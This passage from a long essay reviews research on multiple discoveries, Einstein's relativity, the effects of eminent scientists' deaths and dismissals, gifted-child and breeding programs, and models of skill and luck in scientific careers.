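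Clancy also estimates how long a lost idea would stay lost. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after twenty years. At 10% a year, that falls to 12%. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays constant, but it may rise or fall over time.

Important ideas probably do have a higher rate of simultaneous discovery. The most popular group of similar proteins in Hill and Stein's data drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. But researchers can crowd around a problem only if they can see beforehand that it matters. Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. CRISPR was fragile at first, but after the long delay that Amodei and Wolf interpret differently, two groups independently showed in 2012 that its Cas9 protein could cut DNA at a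 chosen place.

Long separations between scientific communities offer another check. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialties. After it ended, a Soviet colleague helped the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and that no one he asked in America could solve. America had many able mathematicians, but few had worked on such problems.

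Other researchers use multiples as natural experiments. Michaël Bikard searched for "idea twins", pairs of papers that later authors regularly cite in the same parenthesis, and found 10,927 pairs. Because both papers contain roughly the same idea, a difference in what happens to them afterwards must come from something else, such as who published them. In *Made in Academia* (2018), Bikard found that company inventors were less likely to build on a discovery if it came from a university than if its twin came from a firm. A scientist's influence is therefore an imperfect measure of what they discovered.

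Structural biology supplies some of the missing records of losing teams. Researchers usually deposit a protein's structure in a confidential database before publication, so a team's finished work is recorded even if a rival publishes first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost such a race received 21% fewer citations. An earlier draft (Hill and Stein, 2023) estimated that losing reduced their chance of publishing by only 2.6%. Most scooped discoveries in this field are therefore still published, which counts against a large hidden supply of them. However, teams that gave up before depositing a structure do not appear in these records.

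The problem is unusually well defined here, since everyone knows which protein they are studying and what a solution looks like. According to Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom*, the most promising projects on problems like these attract the most competitors, who rush and do worse work.

### Relativity without Einstein

Albert Einstein's two theories of relativity are a useful test because he produced both, ten years apart, yet someone else seems to have been much more likely to discover one than the other.

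Special relativity describes how observers moving at a constant speed relative to each other measure space and time. Its central equations convert one observer's position x and time t into those of another moving at speed v:

x′ = γ(x − vt), t′ = γ(t − vx/c²), where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) and c is the speed of light.

The Dutch physicist Hendrik Lorentz published these equations in 1904. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré had explained in 1900 how moving observers would arrive at something like t′ if they set their clocks by light signals, and in early June 1905 he corrected the remaining errors in Lorentz's theory. Einstein's paper reached its journal at the end of that month, so the equations would have been available just as early without him.

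Lorentz and Poincaré kept the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. They treated time measured at rest in the ether as the true time and a moving observer's time as a convenient fiction. Einstein derived the same equations without the ether, from two principles: the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and light always travels at the same speed. He treated these observers' times as equally true. The two versions predict the same measurements, but it was the new idea of time that changed the questions physicists asked. Whether special relativity was a multiple discovery depends on whether the discovery was the equations or that idea.

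Without Einstein, other physicists would probably have arrived at special relativity before long. Lorentz later blamed his failure on clinging to the idea of true time, and Poincaré never gave it up, but younger physicists were less attached to it. Einstein thought the theory had been ripe for discovery in 1905 and that the French physicist Paul Langevin would have developed it. A delay of perhaps five or ten years seems a reasonable estimate.

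General relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time, is harder to reconcile with Merton's view. Einstein started on it in 1907, when he realized that a person in free fall would not feel his own weight, and took eight years to finish it, with mathematical help from his friend Marcel Grossmann. Planck reportedly advised him against it because he wouldn't succeed, and nobody would believe him if he did.

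The usual candidate for a second discoverer of general relativity is the mathematician David Hilbert. He presented his own version in Göttingen on November 20, 1915, five days before Einstein presented the final equations in Berlin. In 1997 Leo Corry, Jürgen Renn and John Stachel reported that the printer's proofs of Hilbert's paper, dated December 6, lacked those equations and described a different theory from the published one. Part of a page is missing from the proofs, so some historians still dispute their finding.

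Hilbert took up the problem after Einstein lectured on it in Göttingen that summer, and he began with Einstein's idea that the geometry of space and time represents gravity. He would therefore not be an independent discoverer even if he had finished first. Hilbert was one of the best mathematicians alive, and he got close to the answer about five months after Einstein gave him the question.

Others worked on gravity independently. The Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had a theory by 1913 that agreed with special relativity, but it predicted no bending of starlight and got Mercury's orbit wrong. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Newton's theory didn't quite fit Mercury's orbit either, so there was already a reason to look for a better theory. But if the problem had still been unsolved in the 1920s, quantum mechanics would have drawn away many of the people who might have solved it.

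A different route opened in 1939, when Markus Fierz and Wolfgang Pauli wrote down equations for the kind of particle that could carry gravity. In the early 1960s Richard Feynman showed how to derive Einstein's theory from such a particle without first assuming curved space. That suggests a delay of twenty to fifty years. The delay might have been longer, because Feynman knew what theory he was trying to reach. Attempts to have machines rediscover relativity face the same problem.

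## What happened when leading scientists died or were driven out

Nobody can rerun the twentieth century without Einstein, so any estimate of how much later others would have developed his theories is partly guesswork. But economists have studied what happened to research after eminent scientists died in mid-career or governments drove them out of their jobs. If top scientists are replaceable, others should soon fill the gap, and the loss should have little lasting effect.

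It is hard to know what would have happened if a scientist had lived or stayed. His co-authors would have grown older and his topic would have gone out of fashion anyway, so estimates of the effect of losing him depend heavily on the comparison group.

### What collaborators lose

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) starts with 10,349 "superstars", roughly the top 5% of American life scientists by funding, citations, patents or honors. Between 1979 and 2003, 112 of them died suddenly at 67 or younger, while still active in research. On average, each had written papers with 47 other medical school faculty members. The economists matched nearly every one of these co-authors with a control who had a similar career and publication record but had worked with a superstar who did not die.

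After a star died, the co-authors' output fell by about 8% relative to the controls, with more weight given to papers in frequently cited journals. Without the papers written with the star, the fall was about 5%. The decline took three or four years to become clear, and there was no sign of recovery. As a check, the economists assigned random dates of death to the control group and found no effect.

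An 8% fall across 47 co-authors adds up to the output of nearly four researchers, or about two and a half if joint papers with the star don't count.

The co-authors seem to have lost a source of ideas more than a friend with connections. The damage was not significantly worse when the star had recently sat on the panels that award federal health research grants, or when the co-author was a former trainee, though it should have been if connections were what mattered. Nor was it significantly worse when the star had been especially well funded. It did depend on subject matter. The estimates imply a fall of about 17% for the quarter of co-authors whose topics overlapped most with the star's, and between 6% and 7% for the rest. Co-authors of the most heavily cited stars also seem to have lost more. Working at the same institution as the star made no clear difference. The average co-author had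 not published with the star for nine years, so few were missing a partner on a current project.

For these reasons Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the co-authors had lost an irreplaceable source of ideas. That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the fall itself. The extra loss among co-authors with overlapping topics is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance, and the extra loss among co-authors of heavily cited stars falls short of it. The economists called their case circumstantial, and they couldn't rule out that some stars had used their influence with journal editors to help their friends.

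### What outsiders gain

Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested this on the deaths of 452 leading scientists, including deaths after long illnesses, and followed fields of research instead of individual co-authors.

They defined fields very narrowly. They took each paper the star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used PubMed's matching software to find papers on similar topics. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had twelve such papers, and the software found 72 related articles for one of them, on how budding yeast forms spores. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. The controls were 31,142 subfields built the same way around papers by living stars,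 from the same journals and years. They left the star's own papers out of every count.

Within these subfields, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%. The earlier study found a smaller drop of 8% because it counted everything the co-authors published, not only work on the star's topics. Papers by people who had never worked with the star rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the two changes combine to an increase of about 5% (0.11 × −20.7% + 0.89 × 8.6%). The economists' direct estimate of the overall increase was close to this, but too imprecise to distinguish from no change.

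The two studies are compatible, because a star's death can permanently harm the people around the star while the subfield as a whole publishes as much as before.

The additional papers by outsiders were unusually good, at least by citations:

| Citation rank among papers of the same year | Change in outsiders' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
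| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

*Change after a star's death relative to control subfields, worked out from the estimates of Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin. The first three changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero.*

Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on more recent research and on work from outside it. They didn't overturn the subfield's existing work, and Azoulay and colleagues compare their contributions to a large number of small revolutions. Few of their papers would be breakthroughs by the definition used here.

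The economists think that outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Few of the stars were in a position to block outsiders' grants or papers, since only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel in their last five years and another three had edited a journal. Outsiders' papers rose by about 13% after the deaths of the more heavily cited stars, but by only about 4% after the others. These are only correlations, and fields with a very eminent leader may differ in other ways.

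In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues ended by criticizing the stars for tending to hold on to their position "a bit too long". The published version is more careful, with good reason, because the newcomers' total output did not rise. Their work in the dead star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows what that other work would have been worth.

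The main results also hold for sudden deaths alone, which eases the concern that dying scientists had time to choose successors. A bigger limitation is that both studies cover academic life sciences, where small laboratories can change topic fairly easily, which may not be true of particle physicists who share one accelerator.

The number of papers on similar topics recovered within about five years. Other people did different work instead of continuing the star's program, and other scientists cited that work a lot. The recovery supports Merton less than it first appears to, because he claimed that others would make the same discoveries, and a count of papers on similar topics can't establish that.

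### The German dismissals

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law that removed political opponents and people with at least one Jewish grandparent from public posts, including university chairs. Onozuka (2012) reports in a review of the research that between 13% and 18% of scientists at German universities lost their posts within about a year. Those who lost their posts had better records than average, and several had Nobel Prizes. Some departments lost more than half of their scientists, while others in the same university lost none.

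Göttingen lost more than half of its mathematicians. The education minister reportedly asked Hilbert, who had taught there, how mathematics was doing at Göttingen now that it was free of Jewish influence, and Hilbert answered that there was none left.

Because the losses were so uneven, the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare scientists who stayed in badly hit departments with scientists in departments that lost nobody. His *Peer effects in science* (2012) follows physicists, chemists and mathematicians from 1925 to 1938 and finds that losing colleagues in the same department, even outstanding ones, had no effect on the productivity of those who stayed. In a draft of the same research, Waldinger (2009) found that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by roughly an eighth in physics and a sixth in chemistry. These losses are larger than those after the American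 deaths, but in both countries collaboration mattered rather than sharing a building.

Doctoral students depended much more on their department than established scientists did. Another version of the paper, also called *Peer Effects in Science*, attributes this to students not yet having a professional network outside the university. In *Quality Matters* (2010), Waldinger found that a one-standard-deviation drop in faculty quality, a typical difference between departments, lowered a mathematics doctoral student's chance of eventually becoming a full professor by 10 percentage points. Studies of established colleagues therefore miss some of what a leading scientist contributes, because it appears only in the next generation.

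The main threat to these results is that the Nazis did more to universities than dismiss people. The comparison cancels out anything that affected all departments equally, but a department that lost half its members may also have had more political trouble or more new appointments based on party loyalty.

In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared the effects of the dismissals with those of the Allied bombing that later destroyed many German university buildings. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the reduction persisted for decades. Losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and bombed departments recovered. Losing stars did much more damage than losing other scientists.

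Two things make the four-to-one ratio less impressive. The dismissed scientists were better than average, so 10% of the staff was more than 10% of the talent. And a builder and an instrument maker could replace most of what a university laboratory needed in the 1940s. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, accept that basic laboratories and equipment are easy to replace because universities can buy them, but this may not apply to a specialized instrument that took years to build. Still, early data from the war in Ukraine show a pattern similar to the German evidence. Ganguli and Waldinger (2023), in *War and Science in Ukraine*, attribute most of the fall in the country's research output to the loss of people.

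American subfields recovered within a few years, while German departments didn't recover for decades. Anyone in the world who finds a subfield interesting can work in it, but a department has to persuade a particular person to move there, and good scientists prefer to go where other good scientists already are. Most of the dismissed Germans also kept working, but in other countries.

### Where the émigrés went

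In *German Jewish Émigrés and US Invention* (2014), Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger studied some of the chemists who moved to the United States. They compared patents by American inventors in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. After 1933, American patenting rose by 31% more in the émigrés' fields, and the increase lasted for decades.

The émigrés might have gone to America because their fields were already growing there, so the economists also looked at the fields of all the dismissed chemists, whether or not they ended up in America. This comparison is fairer because the Nazis dismissed chemists for their ancestry or politics, not their specialty's prospects in America. It also showed a substantial increase.

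The growth came from people who were new to the émigrés' fields, not from established American inventors becoming more productive. In the American life sciences, newcomers entered a field after its star had died, while in chemistry they entered after stars had arrived. Both findings can be true because the émigrés brought knowledge that was scarce in America, whereas researchers in a field that has had the same leader for twenty years may have little more to learn from that leader.

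A second migration had a very different result. After the Soviet Union collapsed, more than 300 Soviet mathematicians, many of them excellent, settled in the United States. They knew things the Americans didn't, as the story of Diaconis's problem suggests. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), compared Americans in specialties where Soviet mathematics was strong, such as differential equations, with those in specialties where it was weak. If ideas spread freely to everyone nearby, the first group should have benefited more.

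After Soviet mathematicians emigrated to the United States, the American mathematicians whose research overlapped most with theirs published less. They also became more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing, and less likely to write a very highly cited paper. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the loss, and Borjas and Doran found no evidence that American mathematics as a whole had grown much. In *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), they found that Americans tended to leave the fields that had received the most Soviets.

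This result is easy to overinterpret because mathematics departments had a limited number of jobs and journals had a limited number of pages. A journal that prints forty papers a year will still print forty if better mathematicians write them, so counting papers doesn't measure the improvement. Citations have a similar problem, since they measure a paper's share of other mathematicians' attention. Borjas and Doran were partly observing competition for posts, which is weak evidence about whether mathematics had any problems left to solve.

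Someone still has to read, check and build on new results, and adding people who can produce mathematics doesn't automatically add people with time to do that.

### Do ordinary scientists matter?

The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset did not share the assumption behind this focus on stars, that they do most of the important work. In *The Revolt of the Masses* (1930), he wrote that experimental science had advanced largely through the work of astonishingly mediocre men, each doing a small mechanical task. He didn't mean this as praise. If he was right, great discoveries depend on many minor ones, and a thousand geniuses would make little progress without other scientists.

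In *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972), the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole used physicists' citations to test whether minor work feeds major work. If it does, important papers should often cite obscure physicists. They found that physicists mostly cited a small, eminent group at leading departments, and suggested that physics might advance just as fast with considerably fewer physicists. In 2010, Lutz Bornmann, Félix de Moya Anegón and Loet Leydesdorff similarly found that, in several fields, the most highly cited papers cite other highly cited papers more often than average papers do.

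But a list of references is a poor record of what a scientist relied on. Michael and Barbara MacRoberts, who read papers closely for traces of earlier work, estimated in the 1980s that authors cite only about 30% of what influenced them. Scientists may also credit the well-known version of an idea instead of the obscure one they learned it from. And much ordinary work consists of purifying materials, training students and finding out that something doesn't work, which few people cite. The Coles showed that ordinary papers get little credit, but this doesn't settle whether physics could do without the people who write them.

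A better test is to study what happens to inventors when a collaborator is removed. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018), by Xavier Jaravel, Neviana Petkova and Alex Bell, used American tax and patent records to study the early deaths of typical inventors. Eight years later, their co-inventors produced 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than the co-inventors of similar people who did not die. That is about twice the fall among the superstars' co-authors.

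The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because inventors in companies often work in close teams and most of the superstars' co-authors were occasional partners. Jaravel and his co-authors found that the loss came mainly from close teams, whose members had become more valuable to each other over years of working together. Even so, their result weakens one argument for the importance of stars, because a lasting fall in collaborators' output shows only that someone was hard to replace, not that the person was a genius. Azoulay and colleagues expected the deaths of "humdrum" co-authors to have smaller effects than those they had found, but they did not test this.

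### From removing a scientist to adding copies

Suppose a scientist would have five ideas in ten years that nobody else would have. If she dies first, science loses those ideas. Now suppose she lives and a laboratory makes an exact copy of her. If the copy works on the same problems in the same way, it has the same five ideas, and science gains nothing except perhaps some time. If it works on other problems, science may gain five more. A study of her death would measure the same loss in both cases, so it wouldn't show how much a copy would add.

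Removal studies try to estimate how many more discoveries are made with a particular scientist than without them. Anyone who wants to run a million copies of that scientist needs to know how many discoveries each additional copy would add, which could be almost none even if the original scientist added many. Economists use other data to study the separate question of how quickly the return to extra researchers falls.

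The neuroscientist Marder (2015) writes in *Lost voices* that when a scientist dies early, we also lose the science that person would have done, as we lost the songs that John Lennon never wrote. The two studies of superstars count the output of other people, so they can't include the papers that the dead never wrote. If a star would have changed the direction of a field at 65, that loss would not show up in their data. For the same reason, the recovery of a subfield's publication count is weak evidence that nothing important was lost.

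The surge of outsiders suggests a possible drawback of copying. If one dominant scientist discourages people with different ideas, a thousand copies with the same taste in problems might discourage more of them. This may not carry over to software, since a young biologist who is afraid to contradict a famous professor might be willing to contradict a program. But research grants and journal space would still be limited, and competition alone could push people out, as it did when American mathematicians lost jobs to the Soviets.

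Copying minds would, however, prevent the kind of loss that the German universities suffered. They rebuilt their laboratories after the war, but their departments were still weaker decades after the dismissals because they could not find equally good replacements. An institution that keeps a working copy of an able mind can restore that mind if it is lost, even if running a second copy alongside the first adds very little.

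## Attempts to select, breed and train exceptional minds

Nobody can copy a human mind, so an institution that wants another Bardeen has to wait for one to appear. Several people have tried to shorten the wait by finding exceptional children early, breeding for exceptional ability or training children from infancy. It is hard to show that any of these programs produced someone who would not have appeared anyway.

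### Terman's gifted children

In 1921 Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who had introduced IQ testing to American schools, began a study of Californian children with very high scores. He believed that genes alone fixed a person's intelligence and that the country should identify its future leaders early. Stanford Magazine's *The Vexing Legacy of Lewis Terman* (2000) recounts that his assistants searched schools in Los Angeles and the San Francisco area and found a core group of 643 children with IQs of at least 135. Terman added others whom principals or volunteer testers recommended, many of their siblings, and his own son and daughter. By 1928 he had 1,528 subjects.

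Terman's subjects did well by ordinary standards. Two-thirds earned bachelor's degrees, about ten times the national rate, and 97 earned PhDs. In 1954 the men's median income was $10,556, against about $5,800 for American men in white-collar jobs. One subject, Ancel Keys, linked cholesterol to heart disease, and another, Norris Bradbury, directed the Los Alamos laboratory. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whom Terman had tested and turned away did. One was William Shockley, co-inventor of the transistor. *How to raise a genius* (Clynes, 2016) gives his IQ score as 129. The other was Luis Alvarez, who, according to Nautilus, won the 1968 physics prize for work on the bubble chambers in which physicists studied elementary particles.

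Terman also interfered with his own study by writing letters of recommendation and helping several subjects get into Stanford and other universities. He never set up a comparison group, and most of the children were white, urban and middle class, so more of them than average would have gone to college whatever their IQ. Terman's help and the children's backgrounds should have improved their results, which makes the absence of a laureate look worse.

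Terman's record looks less bad given how rare laureates are. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold*, simulated his search through a population of 168,000 candidates, two of them future laureates. At that rate, 1,528 average children would produce about 0.02 laureates. If Terman's children were ten times as likely as average to win, the expected number would still be about 0.2. They concluded that Terman was unlikely to catch either future laureate and that no practical change to his method would have fixed this. Lowering the IQ cutoff from 135 to 129, for example, would have more than doubled the number of children who qualified.

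So Shockley and Alvarez don't discredit IQ tests, though people often suppose they do. But the same arithmetic makes such tests a poor way to find geniuses, since almost no one they select will be one. Nautilus reports that the successful and unsuccessful men in Terman's group had similar IQs.

### Test scores at thirteen

Julian Stanley, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, suspected that a test of mathematical reasoning would have identified both Shockley and Alvarez. In March 1972 he gave the mathematics part of the SAT, a college admissions exam for 16- to 18-year-olds, to 450 bright children aged 12 to 14. Many solved kinds of problems they had never seen in class. A 13-year-old rarely gets a perfect score on a test meant for older students, so Stanley could tell the very able from the extraordinary.

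His Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY) has since tracked about 5,000 people, some of whom scored in the top 0.01% for their age. One SMPY analysis, *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* (Park, 2007), followed 2,409 people in the top 1% for more than 25 years. Even within that 1%, higher scores at age 13 were associated with more patents in adulthood.

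| Group | People with at least one patent |
|---|---|
| US population | about 1% |
| Bottom quarter of the top 1% | 4.8% |
| Top quarter of the top 1% | 13.2% |
| Top 0.01%, SMPY | 15% |
| Top 0.01%, a similar program at Duke University | 9% |

*Patents by score at about age 13, from Lubinski and Benbow and from the results that From Terman to today quotes.*

The two middle figures in the table, quoted in *From Terman to today*, are evidence against the popular idea that extra ability stops mattering above an IQ of about 120. *Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) adds that similar differences remain among people who attended universities of similar quality. Lubinski and Benbow direct the study, so they have a stake in its success, but a wider review by Wai and Brown (2021), *Developmental Histories Facilitating the Emergence of Creative Scientific Expertise*, also found little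 consistent evidence for a threshold.

The difference between the top quarter of the top 1% and the top 0.01% is less impressive. Children in the top 0.01% are at least 25 times as rare, but about the same proportion of them hold patents. This is partly because a child could enter the top group on verbal ability alone, and verbally gifted people tend to write rather than invent. But 44% of the 320 people in SMPY's top group earned doctorates, compared with under 2% of the general population.

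Wai and Brown report that across the general population, cognitive tests correlate with creative achievement at only about 0.2, so they account for about 4% of the variation. Most of that research relied on a questionnaire in which people rated their own achievements. A correlation this weak can still matter a lot at the extremes. If test scores and achievement both follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.2, about 1 person in 740 has achievement at least three standard deviations above the mean. Among people whose test score is three standard deviations above the mean, about 1 in 140 does. These high scorers are then about five times as likely as the general population to reach that level of achievement, but more than 99% of them do not.

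SMPY's results also depend on its definition of success. Of 677 precocious children in one follow-up, 12% had become eminent by the age of 50, but eminence included being a full professor at a major research university. Clynes reports that SAT scores and a test of spatial ability, such as imagining an object from another side, together explained about 18% of the variation in how many patents and papers people produced. Lubinski and Benbow describe the same result differently. Of 563 people tested, 160 had published or patented something by 48, and the scores helped predict the field of that work, such as medicine or the humanities, but not its quality.

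Giving these children harder material seems to help. Clynes says those who skipped a grade were 60% more likely to earn a doctorate or a patent than equally able children who hadn't. The children weren't chosen at random to skip grades, though, so those who did may have been more ambitious to begin with.

### A sperm bank for geniuses

In 1980 Robert Graham, who had made a fortune from shatterproof eyeglass lenses, tried to breed exceptional minds by founding the Repository for Germinal Choice in Escondido, California, to offer women the sperm of Nobel laureates. Shockley, by then a committed eugenicist, was one of the first donors, as WBUR's *The Nobel Prize Sperm Bank* (2005) recounts. According to IFLScience's *What happened to the children of the Nobel sperm bank*, Graham attracted three laureates, but two backed out after he took the idea to the press. He accepted only white donors,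 and recipients had to be white, married and heterosexual. He believed modern society had stopped weeding out "retrograde humans", and he wanted intelligent white men to have more children to make up for it.

The Repository closed in 1999, after producing more than 200 children. The journalist David Plotz found many of them through a series in Slate and reported that none had a laureate for a father. A newsletter, *The Nobel Prize Sperm Bank*, puts the total at 219 and says none of them has won a Nobel Prize. The lack of prizes tells us almost nothing, because at the rate in Warne's simulation, even a hundredfold advantage would give an expected 0.26 laureates among 219 people, and the oldest are still only in their forties. Plotz thought nobody could tell whether Graham had been right. Many records are missing, and women who sought out a genius sperm bank probably also raised their children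 differently.

The plan had a problem even in theory. Breeders estimate how far the average offspring will exceed the population average by multiplying the parents' average advantage by the heritability of the trait. If the donor's IQ is 145, the mother's is 115 and the heritability is one half, the parents' average advantage is 30 points and the expected child has an IQ of 115, the same as the mother's. Some children would score much higher. But Graham hoped to pass on achievement, which depends on much more than IQ.

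### The Polgár sisters

László Polgár, a Hungarian educator, thought that parents could turn any healthy child into a genius, and set out to prove it with his own daughters, Susan, Sofia and Judit. He and his wife Klara taught the girls at home in Budapest and chose chess as their subject. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *Bringing Up Genius* reports that the girls often practiced for eight hours a day. Susan and Judit became grandmasters, and Judit became the strongest female player in history, reaching eighth in the overall world ranking.

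Polgár's experiment is one of the strongest demonstrations of what training can do, because he announced the result in advance and achieved it with all three daughters. But the sisters shared genes as well as lessons, and there was no comparison group. A wealthy chess patron reportedly offered to help Polgár adopt three boys and raise them the same way, which would have been a much better test, but his wife, Klara, talked him out of it.

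The case also doesn't show that practice is enough. The essay *Hungarian Education III* puts each sister's practice at about 50,000 hours by adulthood. It also summarizes Howard's argument in *Does high-level intellectual performance depend on practice alone?* (2011) that many chess masters practiced far less. The sisters reached different levels despite similar upbringings. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience*, a study of chess players, found that the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems helped predict players' ratings even after accounting for practice.

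Chess suits this kind of training unusually well. Every game ends in a clear result, a rating measures progress, and the rules never change. The sisters didn't have to decide what was worth working on, because their father had chosen chess and the game has a fixed goal. A child training to be a scientist can't get eight hours of feedback a day on whether her questions are good.

### Laureates who trained under laureates

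Scientists usually learn from other scientists how to choose problems. The sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, in *Scientific Elite* (1977), studied American Nobel laureates up to 1972 and interviewed 41 of the 56 then living in the United States. Of 92 laureates, 48 (52%) had worked under other laureates as students or junior colleagues, although laureates ran very few American laboratories. The physicist Ernest Rutherford alone trained 11 future winners.

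Teaching is one explanation for why laureates train future laureates. Zuckerman's laureates said they had mainly learned standards and a sense of which problems mattered, rather than facts. But she also described how ambitious students looked for the best scientists, who were themselves looking for outstanding students. If this search worked perfectly, future laureates would train under laureates even if they learned nothing from them.

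In *The Nobel family*, the economist Richard Tol (2024) finds little sign that laureates sway the final choice in favour of their friends. Among scientists worthy of the prize, he writes in LSE's *Nobel dynasties* (2024), having studied under a laureate reduces the chance of winning, though he presumes that it improves the chance of being considered. In a remarkable number of cases, the student won before the teacher.

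Tol also found that 696 of 727 laureates belong to one academic family tree, and that 668 of them descend from Emmanuel Stupanus, a seventeenth-century professor in Basel who argued against empirical evidence. This shared ancestry is weak evidence of a great tradition, because a tree that reaches back several centuries will connect almost everybody.

The German dismissals help separate the two explanations. Students had not chosen to lose their teachers, yet their careers suffered, so teaching or the contacts that came with it must have mattered, at least for becoming a professor. Both explanations probably help account for Nobel Prizes too, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

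### Talent that never reaches science

Creating new talent may matter less than using the talent that already exists. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for high school students, gives every country's team the same problems, so its scores can be used to compare equally able teenagers from rich and poor countries. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) traced what contestants later published. Those from low-income countries produced 34% fewer papers and received 56% fewer citations than those from rich countries who had the same scores.

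The comparison is useful only if Olympiad scores measure something relevant to research, which some mathematicians doubt. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* quotes Goro Shimura's complaint that such problems are artificial and depend on clever tricks, and notes that Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, also called competitions unrepresentative of mathematics. They are surely right about the problems, but Agarwal and Gaule found that people who excelled as teenagers were especially capable of advancing mathematics later. Solving contest problems and doing research may be different skills that often occur in the same people.

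*Who becomes an inventor in America?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2017) linked patent records to tax records for 1.2 million inventors. Children from the richest 1% of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Early test scores, available for some of the children, explained relatively little of the gap.

Growing up around inventors seems to be what matters. Children who did were more likely to invent and tended to patent in the same kinds of technology as the inventors around them. The effect also depended on gender, with girls responding to female inventors. Better schools or richer neighborhoods would not produce such a specific pattern, so Bell and colleagues attribute it to role models or networks.

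Women and people from poor families were as scarce among the inventors of highly cited patents as among inventors in general, which suggests that these obstacles keep out potentially exceptional inventors as well as mediocre ones. The economists infer that there are many "lost Einsteins", people who would have made highly influential inventions if they had met inventors as children. The term is an exaggeration, since producing a highly cited patent is a much smaller achievement than developing the theory of relativity.

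Nobel laureates show a similar pattern. Novosad, Asher and colleagues (2024) estimate that the average science laureate grew up in a household between the 87th and 90th percentiles of socioeconomic status. With equal opportunity and equally distributed talent, the average would be the 50th. Access to opportunity doubled between 1901 and 2023, but it barely became more equal between countries. Talented parents may pass on ability as well as advantages, so some of the gap may not be wasted talent. But cities where children had better chances of moving up economically produced more laureates overall, not only more from poor families.

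Of all the ways to get more exceptional scientists, finding lost Einsteins has the best evidence behind it. A country that finds all of them will have several times as many exceptional scientists as before, but it can't repeat the gain.

### Skill multiplied by luck

Even an ample supply of able people would not deliver breakthroughs on schedule if luck decided which of their papers mattered. In 2016 Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues proposed a simple model of how skill and luck combine. They measured a paper's impact by its citations in the first ten years, c₁₀, and wrote

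c₁₀ = Q × p

Q is a personal factor that stays the same throughout a scientist's career, and p is a luck factor drawn anew for each paper from a distribution that is the same for everyone. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) sets out the full model, which also includes the number of papers a scientist writes.

Suppose two scientists each write five papers and happen to have the same luck, but one has a Q of 4 and the other a Q of 12:

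| Paper | Luck (p) | Citations if Q = 4 | Citations if Q = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 36 | 108 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 36 |

*An invented example of the Q model.*

The second scientist's papers all do three times as well as the first scientist's, but the third paper is the best in both careers because it had the most luck. The five values of p were equally likely to come in any order, so each paper had a 20% chance of being the best. In a career of 50 papers, each has a 2% chance, including the first and the last. A higher Q makes the best paper better but doesn't make it easier to predict when that paper will appear.

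Scientists may still seem to peak young. If someone writes 30 of her 50 papers in the first 15 years of her career, there is a 60% chance that the best one falls in those years, because she wrote more then.

In this model, writing more papers can partly make up for less talent, because each paper is another draw. As with adding teams to a hard problem, this helps only if the draws are independent, which variations on old papers would not be.

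*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) objects that Sinatra and her co-authors tested their model against a weak rival, in which each paper's impact is drawn at random from the impacts of all scientists' papers, and that it is unclear who believed this. A more serious rival is based on studies of repeated misprints, which suggest that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists. Copying brings more citations to papers that are already cited, and it can produce huge differences in success without any differences in talent. According to the same paper, however, the 2016 findings also contradict the simple version of this rival.

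It is also doubtful that Q stays constant. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) replaces it with a factor that can rise temporarily. *Scientific elite revisited* (2020) found that Nobel laureates' three most cited papers come close together more often than they would if each laureate's papers were shuffled. A scientist who has just written her best paper is therefore more likely than usual to write another very good one soon. This would help a funder decide whom to support, but only after a first success.

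A deeper problem is that Q is estimated from citations. A famous scientist at a famous university may get more citations for the same work year after year, and in the model this would look like a high and stable personal factor. Lotka's counts had the same ambiguity, and a longer citation record doesn't remove it.

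## Studies of falling research productivity

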